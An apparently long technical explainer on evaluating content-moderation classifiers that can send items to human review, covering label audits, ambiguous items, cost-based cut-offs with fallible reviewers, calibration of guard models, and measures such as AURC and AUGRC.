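Reusing the queue reviewers' verdicts as true labels would save money but hide the reviewers' errors. In the earlier example, the reviewers block 148 items in A's queue, of which 76 are really safe. If their verdicts serve as true labels, all 148 count as unsafe, and the end-to-end miss rate comes out at 30 / (380 + 148 + 30), or 5.4%, when it is really 9.6%. The false-alarm rate comes out at 1.0% instead of 1.8%.

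Pavlou and colleagues call this incorporation bias, because the result being tested is part of the standard used to test it. Lawyers face it too when they review documents. ACEDS warns that sampling only the discard pile can overestimate recall, and advises also sampling the documents that people have already reviewed. So for A, the 170 queue items in the audit need new labels from people who haven't seen the first verdicts.

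AI models can take over some of the labelling, as long as people check a random share of it. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had three AI models label 37,660 chatbot answers to risky Chinese questions. If all three models agreed, their label stood, and three human experts checked a random 20% of these answers. If the models split two to one, the answer went to a fourth model. The experts checked 40% of these answers, and 80% of those where all three models disagreed. The experts therefore checked more where the labels were most in doubt, but any error shared by all three models remains in the unanimous answers that nobody checked. The experts' corrections in the 20% sample could be scaled up to estimate how many such errors remain, in the same way as the finds from an audit of the safe row.

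### Items without a single true label

The correct label for some items depends on the policy. Alloula and colleagues point out that a request about alcohol is unsafe in many Arabic-speaking countries and fine elsewhere. Auditors therefore need the version of the policy that was in force when the classifier ran.

The label can also depend on who is asking and why. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *CASE-Bench*. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's page on the benchmark, it pairs each of 450 harmful-looking requests with one safe and one unsafe context, giving 900 items. About 21 annotators judged each item, and the majority view became its label. Context substantially affected their judgements. A classifier that sees only the request gives the same answer in both contexts, so whenever the two labels differ, it must be wrong once unless it answers uncertain. Auditors should have the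 full context even if the classifier didn't, because otherwise the audit will overlook misses caused by missing context.

The *CASE-Bench* researchers chose the number of annotators by calculating how many they needed to detect a difference reliably. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) report in *DICES Dataset* that most annotation tasks use only three to five. Suppose 60% of all annotators would call a post unsafe. A majority of three randomly chosen annotators will call it safe 35% of the time, a majority of five 32%, and a majority of 21 still 17%. It therefore helps to keep the individual votes as well as the majority label. The *CASE-Bench* data files record every vote, so an evaluator can tell an 11 to 10 split from a unanimous decision.

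Disagreement can come from careless raters as well as from ambiguous items. Aroyo and colleagues had 123 people rate the same 350 chatbot conversations, allowing "unsure" as an answer, and discarded 19 people's ratings for reasons such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label.

Forcing annotators to choose one label can also hide ambiguity. Two posts may each get 60% of votes for unsafe, one because people firmly disagree and the other because everyone finds both labels reasonable and has to pick one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to separate these cases. Annotators can select every label they consider reasonable, or choose "maybe" when both yes and no are reasonable. In a test of five commercial language models as judges of toxic text, the model chosen with the usual validation method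 performed 34% worse than the one chosen with a method that allowed for ambiguity.

### The nine-cell table

Once annotators can mark an item as ambiguous, the six-cell table needs a third column. Suppose a panel relabels A's test set and finds 200 ambiguous items, of which 60 had counted as unsafe and 140 as safe:

| Classifier A's output | Truly unsafe | Ambiguous | Truly safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
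| Unsafe | 365 | 40 | 70 | 475 |
| Uncertain | 55 | 110 | 685 | 850 |
| Safe | 20 | 50 | 8,605 | 8,675 |
| Total | 440 | 200 | 9,360 | 10,000 |

On the clearly unsafe items, A's miss rate is 20 / 440, or 4.5%. If all the ambiguous items counted as unsafe, it would be 70 / 640, or 10.9%. The original 6% came from labeling each ambiguous item either safe or unsafe. An evaluator can report the miss rate for the clear items, then report separately that A blocked 20% of the ambiguous ones, sent 55% to review and allowed 25%.

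Many benchmarks drop their ambiguous items. Dropping them would lower A's miss rate from 6% to 4.5% without any change in the classifier. It would also remove much of the evidence that the uncertain option works. A sends 55% of the 200 ambiguous items to a person, compared with 12.5% of the clearly unsafe items and 7% of the clearly safe ones. A two-way classifier has to guess on all 200.

The dropped items may also be concentrated in one kind of content. Yang and colleagues marked 465 of their 37,660 answers (1.2%) as "disputed" and left them out of their error rates. Of these, 365 came from two of the 21 techniques used to disguise the questions, both of which involve encoded text. One of the two, which involves asking the chatbot to reply in code, produced 1,750 safe answers, 187 unsafe ones and 215 disputed ones. The unsafe share is 9.7% if the disputed answers are excluded, but including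 them could put it anywhere from 8.7% to 18.7%, depending on how many are really unsafe.

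## Setting the two cut-offs from costs and reviewer time

Classifier A's operator can shorten its queue by moving the two cut-offs closer together, but this would cause more automatic mistakes. The best cut-offs depend on what a miss, a false alarm and a review each cost, and on how often the reviewers are right.

### The rule with perfect reviewers

Let p be the probability that an item is unsafe, and assume for now that reviewers never make mistakes. Each possible output then has an expected cost:

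- Labelling the item safe costs p × miss cost.
- Labelling it unsafe costs (1 − p) × false-alarm cost.
- Labelling it uncertain costs one review, whatever p is.

Comparing the first two costs with the third gives both cut-offs. The cheapest output is

- safe if p < review cost / miss cost,
- unsafe if p > 1 − review cost / false-alarm cost,
- uncertain otherwise.

Suppose a miss costs 100, a false alarm 10 and a review 1. The review zone then runs from a 1% to a 90% chance of being unsafe. An item with a 2% chance goes to a person, because labelling it safe would cost 2 on average. So does an item with an 85% chance, because blocking it would cost 1.5 on average.

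The rule goes back to C. K. Chow, who wrote about character-recognition machines in 1957 and described the best rule for declining to answer in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) gives the two-class version, in which either kind of error costs 1 and a review costs c, so the review zone runs from c to 1 − c.

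A review zone exists only if the lower cut-off is below the upper one, which means

review cost / miss cost + review cost / false-alarm cost < 1.

In the example the sum is 0.11. If a review cost more than about 9.1 instead of 1, no item would be worth reviewing, and the operator would do best with a single cut-off at 10 / 110, or about 0.09. When both errors cost the same, reviewing is worthwhile for some items only if a review costs less than half as much as an error.

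### Reviewers who make mistakes

Now suppose that reviewers miss 20% of the unsafe items they see and wrongly block 10% of the safe ones, as in the earlier example. The cost of sending an item to review then depends on p:

1 + p × 0.2 × 100 + (1 − p) × 0.1 × 10 = 2 + 19p.

Labelling an item safe has a lower expected cost than review if 100p < 2 + 19p, which means p < 2/81. Labelling it unsafe has a lower expected cost than review if 10(1 − p) < 2 + 19p, which means p > 8/29. The review zone therefore shrinks from 0.01–0.90 to about 0.025–0.28.

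| Probability unsafe | Cost of labelling safe | Cost of labelling unsafe | Cost of perfect review | Cost of fallible review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.5 | 9.95 | 1 | 2.1 |
| 0.02 | 2 | 9.8 | 1 | 2.4 |
| 0.10 | 10 | 9 | 1 | 3.9 |
| 0.50 | 50 | 5 | 1 | 11.5 |
| 0.95 | 95 | 0.5 | 1 | 20.1 |

The upper cut-off moves most because items near it are mostly unsafe, so blocking them automatically already has a low expected cost. A reviewer can prevent a false alarm, which has a cost of 10, but may also release an unsafe item, which has a cost of 100. If reviewers missed 20% of unsafe items but never blocked a safe one, the upper cut-off would still fall to 0.30. If they blocked 10% of safe items but never missed an unsafe one, it would stay at 0.89.

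Whether Classifier A's 475 blocked items are worth reviewing depends on how accurate the reviewers are. On average, the items are 80% likely to be unsafe. With perfect reviewers, checking them all would cost 475 and prevent 95 false alarms worth 950. Reviewers who miss 20% of unsafe items would free about 85 legitimate items, worth 850, but also release 76 unsafe ones, at a cost of 7,600.

For other costs, with m and w again standing for the reviewers' two error rates on the queue, the cut-offs are

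lower = (review cost + w × false-alarm cost) / ((1 − m) × miss cost + w × false-alarm cost),

upper = ((1 − w) × false-alarm cost − review cost) / ((1 − w) × false-alarm cost + m × miss cost).

The condition for a review zone becomes

review cost / miss cost + review cost / false-alarm cost + m + w < 1.

In the example, the sum is 0.41. Even free reviews would be useless if m and w added up to 1, as they do for a reviewer who tosses a coin.

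These formulas use the same m for every item, which is probably too pessimistic at the upper end. Reviewers who miss 20% of the unsafe items in today's queue may miss a much smaller share of the blatant ones that score just above the queue's range. If they missed only 5% of those, the upper cut-off would be 0.57 instead of 0.28. Before raising the upper cut-off, an operator should have reviewers judge a sample of the items that would join the queue.

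Unsafe posts can also do harm while they wait for review. If queued posts stay visible and get 40% of their views before review, review fails to prevent 52% of the harm from the unsafe ones (20% plus 40% of the other 80%). Setting m to 0.52 narrows the zone to 0.04–0.13.

### When the costs are unknown

Few platforms can measure the harm of a missed threat in the same units as ten minutes of a reviewer's time. An operator who can't compare the two can set limits instead.

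One option is to cap both error rates and minimise the review rate. Suppose the classifier may label at most 6% of unsafe items safe and at most 1% of safe items unsafe. The operator raises the lower cut-off until 6% of the unsafe items in a labelled set score below it, and lowers the upper cut-off until 1% of the safe items score above it. Moving each cut-off as far as its cap allows leaves the smallest possible queue, which for classifier A is again 850 items. If the cut-offs meet before reaching either cap, no items need review.

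Caps on the end-to-end rates are harder to meet. If reviewers miss 20% of the unsafe items they see, A's end-to-end miss rate is 9.6%. To lower it to 6% by moving only the lower cut-off, the operator would have to send at least 23 of A's 30 missed items to review. Even sending all 30 would leave a miss rate of 4.8%, because reviewers would see 120 unsafe items and miss 24 of them. To go lower, the operator would need better reviewers or a lower upper cut-off, so that A blocks more unsafe items itself.

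The other option is to fix the number of reviews and minimise the harm from errors. The operator then doesn't need to set a cost for each review, but still has to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one miss. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that three versions of the problem have the same kind of solution. The first has known costs, the second caps the average cost of errors among decided items, and the third sets a minimum coverage. In all three, the best method is to calculate the expected cost of answering safe and of answering unsafe for each item, and decline to decide when the lower of the two is above a cut-off.

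With a cost of 100 for a miss and 10 for a false alarm, a cut-off of 1 on this expected cost gives the original zone of 0.01 to 0.90. If the review queue is too long, raising the cut-off to 3 narrows the zone to 0.03 to 0.70, and raising it to 5 narrows the zone to 0.05 to 0.50. The operator raises the cut-off until the available staff can handle the queue.

That ranking also assumes perfect reviewers. Items at 0.05 and 0.50 rank equally because deciding either one automatically would cost 5. With the example's fallible reviewers, and before counting the cost of the review itself, reviewing the first item saves about 3, while reviewing the second adds 5.5 to the cost. A review budget should therefore go to the items on which the actual reviewers save the most.

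A cap on selective risk, the share of automatic decisions that are wrong, is a poor substitute for two separate caps because it doesn't distinguish misses from other errors. Classifier A makes 125 errors in 9,150 decisions, a selective risk of 1.4%. If all 125 were misses, the selective risk would be the same but the miss rate would be 25%. Another common mistake is to use the cap itself as the cut-off. On average, 0.35% of the items that A labels safe are unsafe, but the items nearest the cut-off are riskier. A cut-off of 0.0035 would therefore send many more items to review than a cap of 0.35% requires.

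*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) proposes another kind of limit, on the reject rates. The method searches step by step from both ends of the ROC curve, which plots the share of unsafe items caught against the false-alarm rate at every cut-off. It stops at the two points that satisfy the limits.

Cut-offs chosen to meet limits still imply a cost for each kind of error, and an operator can use the cost rule to calculate these costs and check whether they are sensible. The hate-speech detector of Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues had cut-offs of 0.031 and 0.80. If its scores are true probabilities and its reviewers make no mistakes, these cut-offs are best for a platform where a missed hateful post costs as much as 32 reviews and a wrongly flagged post costs as much as five. A manager who can't estimate the cost of a miss from scratch may still be able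 to say that 32 reviews is much too low.

### Why the scores must be calibrated

The cost rule needs probabilities, but a classifier's score may not be a true probability. A score is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency, so that 5% of the items scored 0.05 are unsafe. Suppose a classifier gives a score of 0.005 to 1,000 items, but 50 of them are unsafe, which is a true probability of 0.05. The rule labels them all safe, and the 50 misses cost 5,000. Sending all 1,000 items to the fallible reviewers would have cost 2,950.

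Guard models' confidence tends not to match their accuracy. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine models, including three versions of Llama Guard, on 12 public datasets. They grouped each model's answers by confidence and measured the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error. The lowest average error for any model was 14.4% on prompts and 11.4% on replies. Most models were overconfident, with a large share of answers at 90% confidence or more.

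A classifier with a good F1 score can still be poorly calibrated. On prompts written to get round a chatbot's safety training, the guard model WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% and a calibration error of 34.9%. A single word can also change the scores a lot. The first Llama Guard gave a blank prompt a 75.5% probability of being safe, and a prompt consisting only of the word "unsafe" 18.2%. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, but an operator has to measure their calibration to find out. Expected calibration error averages over all scores, so even a low value doesn't guarantee accuracy around 0.025, where the operator needs it.

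Temperature scaling, one standard correction, converts the score to log-odds, divides by a number T and converts back. With T = 2, a score of 0.002 becomes 0.043, which moves the item from safe to review. The operator chooses T to fit labelled data. Liu and colleagues fitted it on one small dataset and applied it to the others, which lowered the average error for most models, usually by only a few points. WildGuard's error on prompts fell from 14.4% to 14.0%, but the error of the best model on replies rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. They also tried correcting each model using its answer to a blank input, which needs no labelled data. This helped most models on prompts but made several much worse on replies.

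Calibration also depends on prevalence. If a score of 0.10 is calibrated on a test set that is half unsafe, an item with that score has odds of 1 to 9 of being unsafe. At a prevalence of 5%, the starting odds are 19 times lower, so the item's odds fall to 1 to 171, a probability of about 0.6%. An item that would go to review at 0.10 is now below even the lower cut-off for perfect reviewers.

An operator with enough labelled items can avoid the need for calibrated probabilities. Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out that the rule never uses the exact value of p, only whether it is above or below each cut-off. They train separate two-way classifiers to answer those two questions. With an existing classifier, the operator can try many pairs of cut-offs on the raw score, fill in the six-cell table for each, and choose the pair with the lowest total cost:

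miss cost × (c + b × m) + false-alarm cost × (d + e × w) + review cost × (b + e).

The counts first need adjusting to the live prevalence. For classifier A and the fallible reviewers, the formula then gives a total cost of 7,360, made up of 4,800 for 48 misses, 1,710 for 171 false alarms and 850 for the reviews. Blocking the whole queue without review would cost 11,550, and allowing it all would cost 12,950.

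*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) supports this approach. It shows that Chow's rule is no longer the best rule when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate cut-offs for each class. But neither calibration nor better cut-offs can help much if the scores put the items in the wrong order, and cut-offs chosen on one language may fail on another.

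### Choosing cut-offs on separate data

An operator should report error rates on different items from those used to choose the cut-offs. If an operator moves the lower cut-off until exactly 30 of 500 unsafe items fall below it, the miss rate on those items is bound to be 6%. On new items it could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 8.5%. Trying hundreds of pairs of cut-offs and keeping the lowest-cost pair makes this problem worse, because that pair was selected partly for how well it happened to fit the sample.

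The usual solution is to divide the labelled items into separate sets for training and calibrating the classifier, choosing the cut-offs, and measuring the result once. Related items, such as copies of one viral post, should stay in the same set. An operator who must keep the true miss rate below 6% also needs a margin. If the set for choosing cut-offs contains 500 unsafe items, the operator can be 95% confident of staying below 6% only if the chosen cut-off misses no more than about 20 of them.

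### What reviews saved in one study

Bachar and colleagues combined costs, a confidence estimate and separate data in one moderation system. When a language model gave one of their two inconclusive codes, they asked it again, allowing only yes or no, instead of sending the item straight to a person. A second, much simpler model then estimated the chance that each answer was correct, using any inconclusive code as one of its inputs. Answers with estimates below a cut-off went to review. The researchers chose that cut-off on a fifth of the training data and applied it unchanged to the test set.

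The experiments covered nine language models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-14B. All nine were tested on 1,500 short videos in 12 languages, and seven were also tested on 1,680 English texts. On the texts, a second model used to predict the language models' errors did so better than any single confidence signal for nearly every language model, and sent 16% to 26% of answers to review. On the videos, it sent 5% to 27% to review, and the gains were less consistent.

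The reported savings were large. For GPT-4o mini on the texts, the paper gives a cost of $38 with the second model, $132 with the best single signal and $127 for trusting every answer. But these figures can't be compared with each other, because of the cost formula:

error cost × errors missed + (review cost − error cost) × errors caught + review cost × correct answers reviewed.

The paper describes the formula as the cost relative to always trusting the model. Always trusting the model should therefore score zero, but under the formula it scores the full cost of every error. Catching an error removes its cost from the first term and also adds a credit in the middle term. In the study, a review costs about 0.64 times as much as an error, so catching an error should save 0.36 of an error's cost, but the formula counts the saving as 1.36.

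The published tables contain enough data to recalculate the combined cost of errors and reviews. The 135 errors in the test set cost $127, or $0.94 each, so a review costs about $0.60. The 148 reviews for GPT-4o mini therefore cost $89, more than twice the printed total. Solving the formula for the number of missed errors gives about 40, which cost another $38.

| What goes to review | Reviews | Printed cost | Recalculated full cost |
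|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | $127 | $127 |
| Answers picked by the best single signal | 331 | $132 | $229 |
| Answers picked by the second model | 148 | $38 | $127 |

By this calculation, the second model was far better than the single signal but saved nothing compared with having no reviewers. The exact figure is uncertain because Bachar and colleagues reported 150 errors in an earlier preprint with the same tables, which makes the full cost $123. The paper's F1 scores also fit 150 errors, with 105 caught and 45 missed, and those counts imply a saving of about 7%. All three results are far below the 70% saving that a reader would get by comparing $38 with $127. For the other six language models tested on the texts, the same calculation with 135 errors gives $133 to $170, which is more than the cost of always trusting them. The preprint's check on other review prices has a similar problem.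 With the cut-off fixed, the cost for GPT-4o mini goes from 78 to 38 to 178 as the review price rises, although a higher price for the same reviews can't lower the total.

The double credit can also put the cut-off in the wrong place. With a penalty of 0.64 per review, reviewing an answer is worthwhile only if the answer has more than a 64% chance of being wrong, even with perfect reviewers. The printed formula makes reviews seem worthwhile from 32%. The researchers mostly chose cut-offs near 50%, so their system probably requested many reviews that weren't worthwhile.

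They estimated the cost of an error as the business lost when customers notice mistakes and leave. The same second model could be well worth using where errors are more serious. If a review cost a tenth as much as an error, the 148 reviews would cut the full cost by about 60%, based on the counts that fit the F1 scores, and reviewing more answers would save even more.

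## Comparing classifiers that send different amounts to review

The penalties for errors and reviews that are used to set one classifier's cut-offs can also be used to compare two classifiers. Error rates alone are not enough if the review rates differ, because sending more items to review can lower both error rates without improving the classifier.

### Classifier B

Classifier B, also invented, labels the same 10,000 items as A:

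| Classifier B's output | Truly unsafe | Truly safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 420 | 190 | 610 |
| Uncertain | 20 | 190 | 210 |
| Safe | 60 | 9,120 | 9,180 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

B's miss rate is 12% and its false-alarm rate is 2%, both twice A's. But A sends 850 items to review, about four times as many as B's 210.

Scoring the uncertain answers doesn't show that one classifier is clearly better either. If queued posts stay visible until someone reviews them, A lets through 24% of unsafe posts and B 16%. If the platform hides them, A lets through fewer unsafe posts than B (6% against 12%) but holds back more safe ones (9% against 4%).

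### The review cost at which B becomes cheaper

Take the same reviewers as before, who miss 20% of the unsafe items they see and wrongly block 10% of the safe ones. After review, A has 48 misses and 171 false alarms. B has 60 + 4 = 64 misses and 190 + 19 = 209 false alarms. If a miss costs 100, a false alarm 10 and a review r, the totals are

cost of A = 4,800 + 1,710 + 850r = 6,510 + 850r,

cost of B = 6,400 + 2,090 + 210r = 8,490 + 210r.

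Classifier A sends 640 more items to review than B, which prevents 16 misses and 38 false alarms with a combined cost of 1,980. If each review costs r, the two classifiers have the same total cost when 640r = 1,980, so r is about 3.1. A has the lower total cost if a review costs less than that, and B does if it costs more. At the review cost of 1 used so far, the total is 7,360 for A and 8,700 for B.

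The break-even cost can change a lot with the reviewers and the content:

| Situation | Misses A prevents | False alarms A prevents | Extra reviews | Break-even review cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 16 | 38 | 640 | 3.1 |
| Perfect reviewers | 30 | 95 | 640 | 6.2 |
| Reviewers miss 40% of unsafe items | 2 | 38 | 640 | 0.9 |
| Prevalence of 1% instead of 5% | 3.2 | 39.6 | 608 | 1.2 |

Reviewers who miss 40% of unsafe items release 36 of the 90 in A's queue, which almost cancels A's advantage in misses. B then has a slightly lower total cost, even at a review cost of 1. An operator who assumed perfect reviewers would choose the wrong classifier at any review cost between 0.9 and 6.2.

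These totals are for A and B at one pair of cut-offs each. If the costs are known, the operator should find the cut-offs that give each classifier its lowest total, then compare those two totals, even if the review rates differ.

### Comparing without knowing the costs

Some comparisons don't depend on the cost of a review. Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević (2015), in *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection*, identify three, assuming that a review never costs more than an error:

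- If two systems review the same number of items, the one with more correct automatic decisions is better.
- If they make the same number of correct automatic decisions, the one that reviews more is better, because it makes fewer errors.
- If they make the same number of automatic errors, the one that reviews less is better.

A and B don't fit any of these cases. A makes 9,025 correct automatic decisions and 125 wrong ones, while B makes 9,540 and 250, so A makes 125 fewer errors but sends 640 more items to review. Condessa and colleagues assign each error a loss of 1 and assume reviewers are always right. Under those assumptions, A is better only if the loss from a review is less than 125/640, or about a fifth of the loss from an error.

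They also propose three measures for a system at a given review rate. Nonrejected accuracy is the share of automatic decisions that are right, which is 98.6% for A and 97.4% for B. It equals 1 minus selective risk, so it usually favours the system that sends more to review.

The other two measures require knowing what the classifier would have answered if it had to choose. Suppose that A would get 620 of its 850 uncertain items right and 230 wrong. Classification quality counts a review as a good decision if it replaces an error and a bad one if it replaces a correct answer:

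(9,025 + 230) / 10,000 = 92.6%.

With no reviews, the same formula gives A's forced-choice accuracy, 96.5%, so the uncertain option seems to make A worse. This happens because classification quality rises only if more than half of the reviewed items would have been errors. That is the right test only if a review is half as bad as an error. If reviewers make no mistakes and all errors are equally bad, A's uncertain option is worthwhile when a review is less than 27% (230/850) as bad as an error.

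Rejection quality compares the odds of an error in the queue with the odds of an error overall:

(230 / 620) / (355 / 9,645) ≈ 10.

A large share of the items A sends to review are therefore ones it would have got wrong. But a classifier would have an infinite rejection quality if it deferred only one item and would have got that item wrong, no matter how many errors it made on the others.

Like selective risk, none of the three measures distinguishes misses from false alarms.

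### Matching the review rate

If the number of reviewers is fixed, it makes sense to compare the classifiers at the same review rate. The evaluator can widen the gap between B's cut-offs until B also sends 850 items to review. B might then have 25 misses and 80 false alarms, fewer of both than A, even though its published error rates were twice as high. It might also have far more errors than that. The 640 extra reviews could cover all of B's 250 automatic errors or none of them, depending on how well B's scores identify its mistakes, and the six-cell table at a review rate of 2.1% doesn't show how many they would cover.

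A matched review rate does not fix both cut-offs. B's 850 reviews could be mostly posts it would otherwise allow, which would lower its miss rate, or mostly posts it would otherwise block, which would lower its false-alarm rate. The evaluator has to choose both classifiers' cut-offs by the same rule, such as minimizing expected loss with 850 reviews.

Evaluators without access to the scores can still use random deferral as a baseline. If B sent a random 640 of its 9,790 decided items to review, it would avoid about 6.5% of its errors of each kind. Its miss rate would fall from 12% to 11.2% and its false-alarm rate from 2% to 1.9%. A's rates of 6% and 1% are much lower than that, so A's advantage doesn't come from the number of reviews alone. (Random deferral leaves selective risk unchanged on average, because it removes right and wrong decisions in the same proportion.)

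The MAYBE class in *Auxiliary uncertainty signals for LLM-assisted systematic review screening* shows why both checks are useful. The study trained a classifier to sort medical papers into include, exclude and MAYBE, and compared rules for MAYBE on 20,796 results from eight drug reviews. One rule flags a paper if its probabilities of inclusion and exclusion differ by less than 0.15. Another flags a paper if its entropy, which is highest when the two probabilities are equal, is above 90% of the maximum.

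| Rule for MAYBE | Share of all papers flagged | Share of relevant papers flagged | Ratio to random flagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small probability gap | 14.5% | 21.1% | 1.46 |
| High entropy | 42.2% | 53.1% | 1.26 |

Both rules rank papers by how close they are to a 50% chance of inclusion, so at a matched review rate they would flag exactly the same papers. The entropy rule flags two and a half times as many relevant papers because it covers a wider range of probabilities (about 32% to 68%, against 42.5% to 57.5%), not because it is a better detector. The extra 27.7% of papers it flags contain 32% of the relevant ones, hardly more than a random 27.7% would.

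The last column shows how many relevant papers get a second look, not how many errors that prevents, since the classifier would have included some of them anyway. The study's definition of recall leaves out papers labelled MAYBE, so recall figures for the two rules would describe different sets of papers. A language model, rather than people, handled the MAYBE papers, with the classifier's scores added to its instructions. Its average recall was 0.92 with the scores and 0.91 without, and the study found no significant difference on any measure.

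### The risk–coverage curve

An evaluator who has the confidence scores can compare classifiers across review rates with a risk–coverage curve, which shows selective risk at every coverage. To draw it, the evaluator sorts the items from most to least confident, then calculates the error rate among the most confident 1%, 2% and so on up to 100%. If confidence is a good guide to errors, the curve rises towards the right, where the classifier also has to decide the items it is least confident about. Random deferral gives a flat line on average. When two classifiers' curves cross, neither is better at every review rate.

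Some classifiers provide results at only one review rate. Hendrickx and colleagues note that if a model learns the task and when to decline together, changing the review rate can mean retraining it completely.

The usual curve also leaves out many sensible settings. Sorting by confidence always makes the uncertain band symmetrical around 0.5, so the curve doesn't include asymmetrical cut-offs such as the hate-speech detector's 0.031 and 0.80.

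Two separate curves solve this problem and also show whether errors are misses or false alarms. One plots the miss rate against the review rate, and the other plots the false-alarm rate against the review rate. At each review rate, the cut-offs depend on how serious the platform considers each type of error. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) similarly plots the false-negative rate on critical classes at each coverage level.

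### AURC and AUGRC

Researchers often reduce the curve to the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), which is the average selective risk over all coverages. Lower is better. Franc and colleagues interpret it as the expected selective risk when coverage is picked uniformly at random. Few operators would pick coverage that way. A and B both decide more than 90% of items automatically, but half of the coverages in the AURC average are below 50%.

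Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, criticise AURC for giving too much weight to confident errors. At low coverage, selective risk divides the errors by a very small number of decided items, so one confident error can dominate it. Their replacement, the area under the generalized risk–coverage curve (AUGRC), divides by all items at every coverage, including those sent to review. The difference is easy to see with ten items and one error:

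| Position of the error | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| Most confident item | 0.293 | 0.100 |
| Second most confident | 0.193 | 0.090 |
| Fifth most confident | 0.085 | 0.060 |
| Least confident | 0.010 | 0.010 |

Moving the error from first place to second lowers AURC by a third and AUGRC by a tenth. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, derive the weight that AURC gives each error in a large sample. The weight is −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of all items with lower confidence than the error. An error in the middle of the ranking has a weight of 0.69, and one with higher confidence than 99% of items has a weight of 4.6, over six times as much. In AUGRC the weight is proportional to G, so the more confident error counts only about twice as much as the other.

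At a review rate of 10%, a confident error and an error in the middle of the ranking both go unreviewed, and they do equal harm if the mistakes are equally serious. The fact that no affordable amount of review would catch the confident error is therefore not a reason to give it extra weight. AURC separates the two so sharply because it includes coverages that no platform would use.

The choice of measure can change how methods rank. Traub and colleagues compared 13 ways of scoring confidence on six image datasets, and the top three methods changed on five of the six when they replaced AURC with AUGRC. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, AURC rated one method above a rival that was more accurate and better at ranking its errors. This happened because of a few confident errors on pictures that were ambiguous or mislabeled. Safety test sets have many disputed labels, so AURC may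 partly measure the annotators' mistakes.

AUGRC has a simple formula:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × accuracy × error rate + ½ × error rate².

AUROC here is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) points out that AUGRC therefore ranks equally accurate methods exactly as AUROC does. In one of the paper's tests, one of two confidence scores did better on AUGRC, while the other did better by 8.2 percentage points at a single operating point, although neither difference was statistically clear. An operator who knows the review rate should therefore compare classifiers at that rate or average over a narrow range around it, as in the partial AUGRC that Traub and colleagues suggest.

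In their usual form, both areas count a miss and a false alarm as one error each. AUGRC can also use an error function that weights them differently. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sets a separate penalty for each item and scores 20 language models on 15,000 questions. A correct answer or a justified refusal earns 1 point, an unnecessary refusal loses 2, and a wrong answer loses an amount that depends on its likely consequences. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly and Gemini 3.6 Flash 62%, but Gemini scored higher overall (0.82 to 0.73), largely because it refused more of the questions that had no proper answer. The penalties come mainly from AI judges comparing which failures would be worse, and humans checked selected items. A platform would need to replace these penalties with its own.

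### Ranking errors in content moderation

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) measures how well confidence identifies the errors of language models used as moderators. The test has about 1,400 items, about 200 from each of seven safety benchmarks, with roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless items. Each model must either flag an item or leave it, and its confidence is the probability it gives to that answer. The table gives each model's error rate on the items it still decides when people review those it is least confident about. The last number in each model name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

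| Model | Nothing reviewed | 20% reviewed | 50% reviewed | Miss rate, nothing reviewed | False-alarm rate, nothing reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 7.3% | 4.4% | 9% | 19% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 12.6% | 8.4% | 8% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.5% | 13.7% | 8.4% | 26% | 15% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.5% | 20.9% | 12.0% | 10% | 40% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 29.0% | 24.7% | 54% | 10% |
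| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4% | 43.3% | 33.2% | 8% | 85% |

Reviewing the half of the items each model is least confident about removes 84% of Qwen2.5-32B's errors from the automatic decisions, but only 62% of OLMo's. Reviewing a random half would remove 50% of each model's errors. Hu treats the Qwen2.5-32B result as indicative only, because the model ran once, at mixed numerical precision. A large platform could not review half its content, and reviewing 20% barely lowers OLMo's error rate.

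The size of the improvement from human review is a poor basis for choosing a model. Llama's error rate falls by 13 percentage points when people review half the items, more than Qwen2.5-32B's does, but Llama is still wrong on a third of the other half.

OLMo's result also depends on how the evaluator chooses what people review. Its average error rate falls to 19.3% if they review the least confident half of each benchmark, but only to 24.7% if they review the least confident half overall. This suggests that the same confidence corresponds to different error rates on different kinds of content.

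Gemma and Qwen2.5-7B have the same selective risk of 8.4% at half coverage. With nothing reviewed, however, Gemma wrongly flags 27% of harmless items and misses 8% of harmful ones, while Qwen2.5-7B wrongly flags 15% and misses 26%. The 8.4% doesn't show how much of that difference remains after review. Prevalence also affects which classifier makes fewer errors. With no review, Gemma makes fewer on the balanced test, but if only 5% of items were harmful, its overall error rate would be about 26% and Qwen2.5-7B's about 16%.

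Rescaling the confidence does not help with any of this. Hu used temperature scaling on each model, which cut the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. But dividing every score's log-odds by the same number leaves the items in the same order of confidence. If the operator reviews the least confident 20%, the same items go to people before and after rescaling. The queue changes only if the operator keeps a fixed cut-off, such as 90% confidence, because more or fewer items then fall below it. OLMo had the lowest calibration error of the five models in Hu's main ranking, but it gained the least from review.

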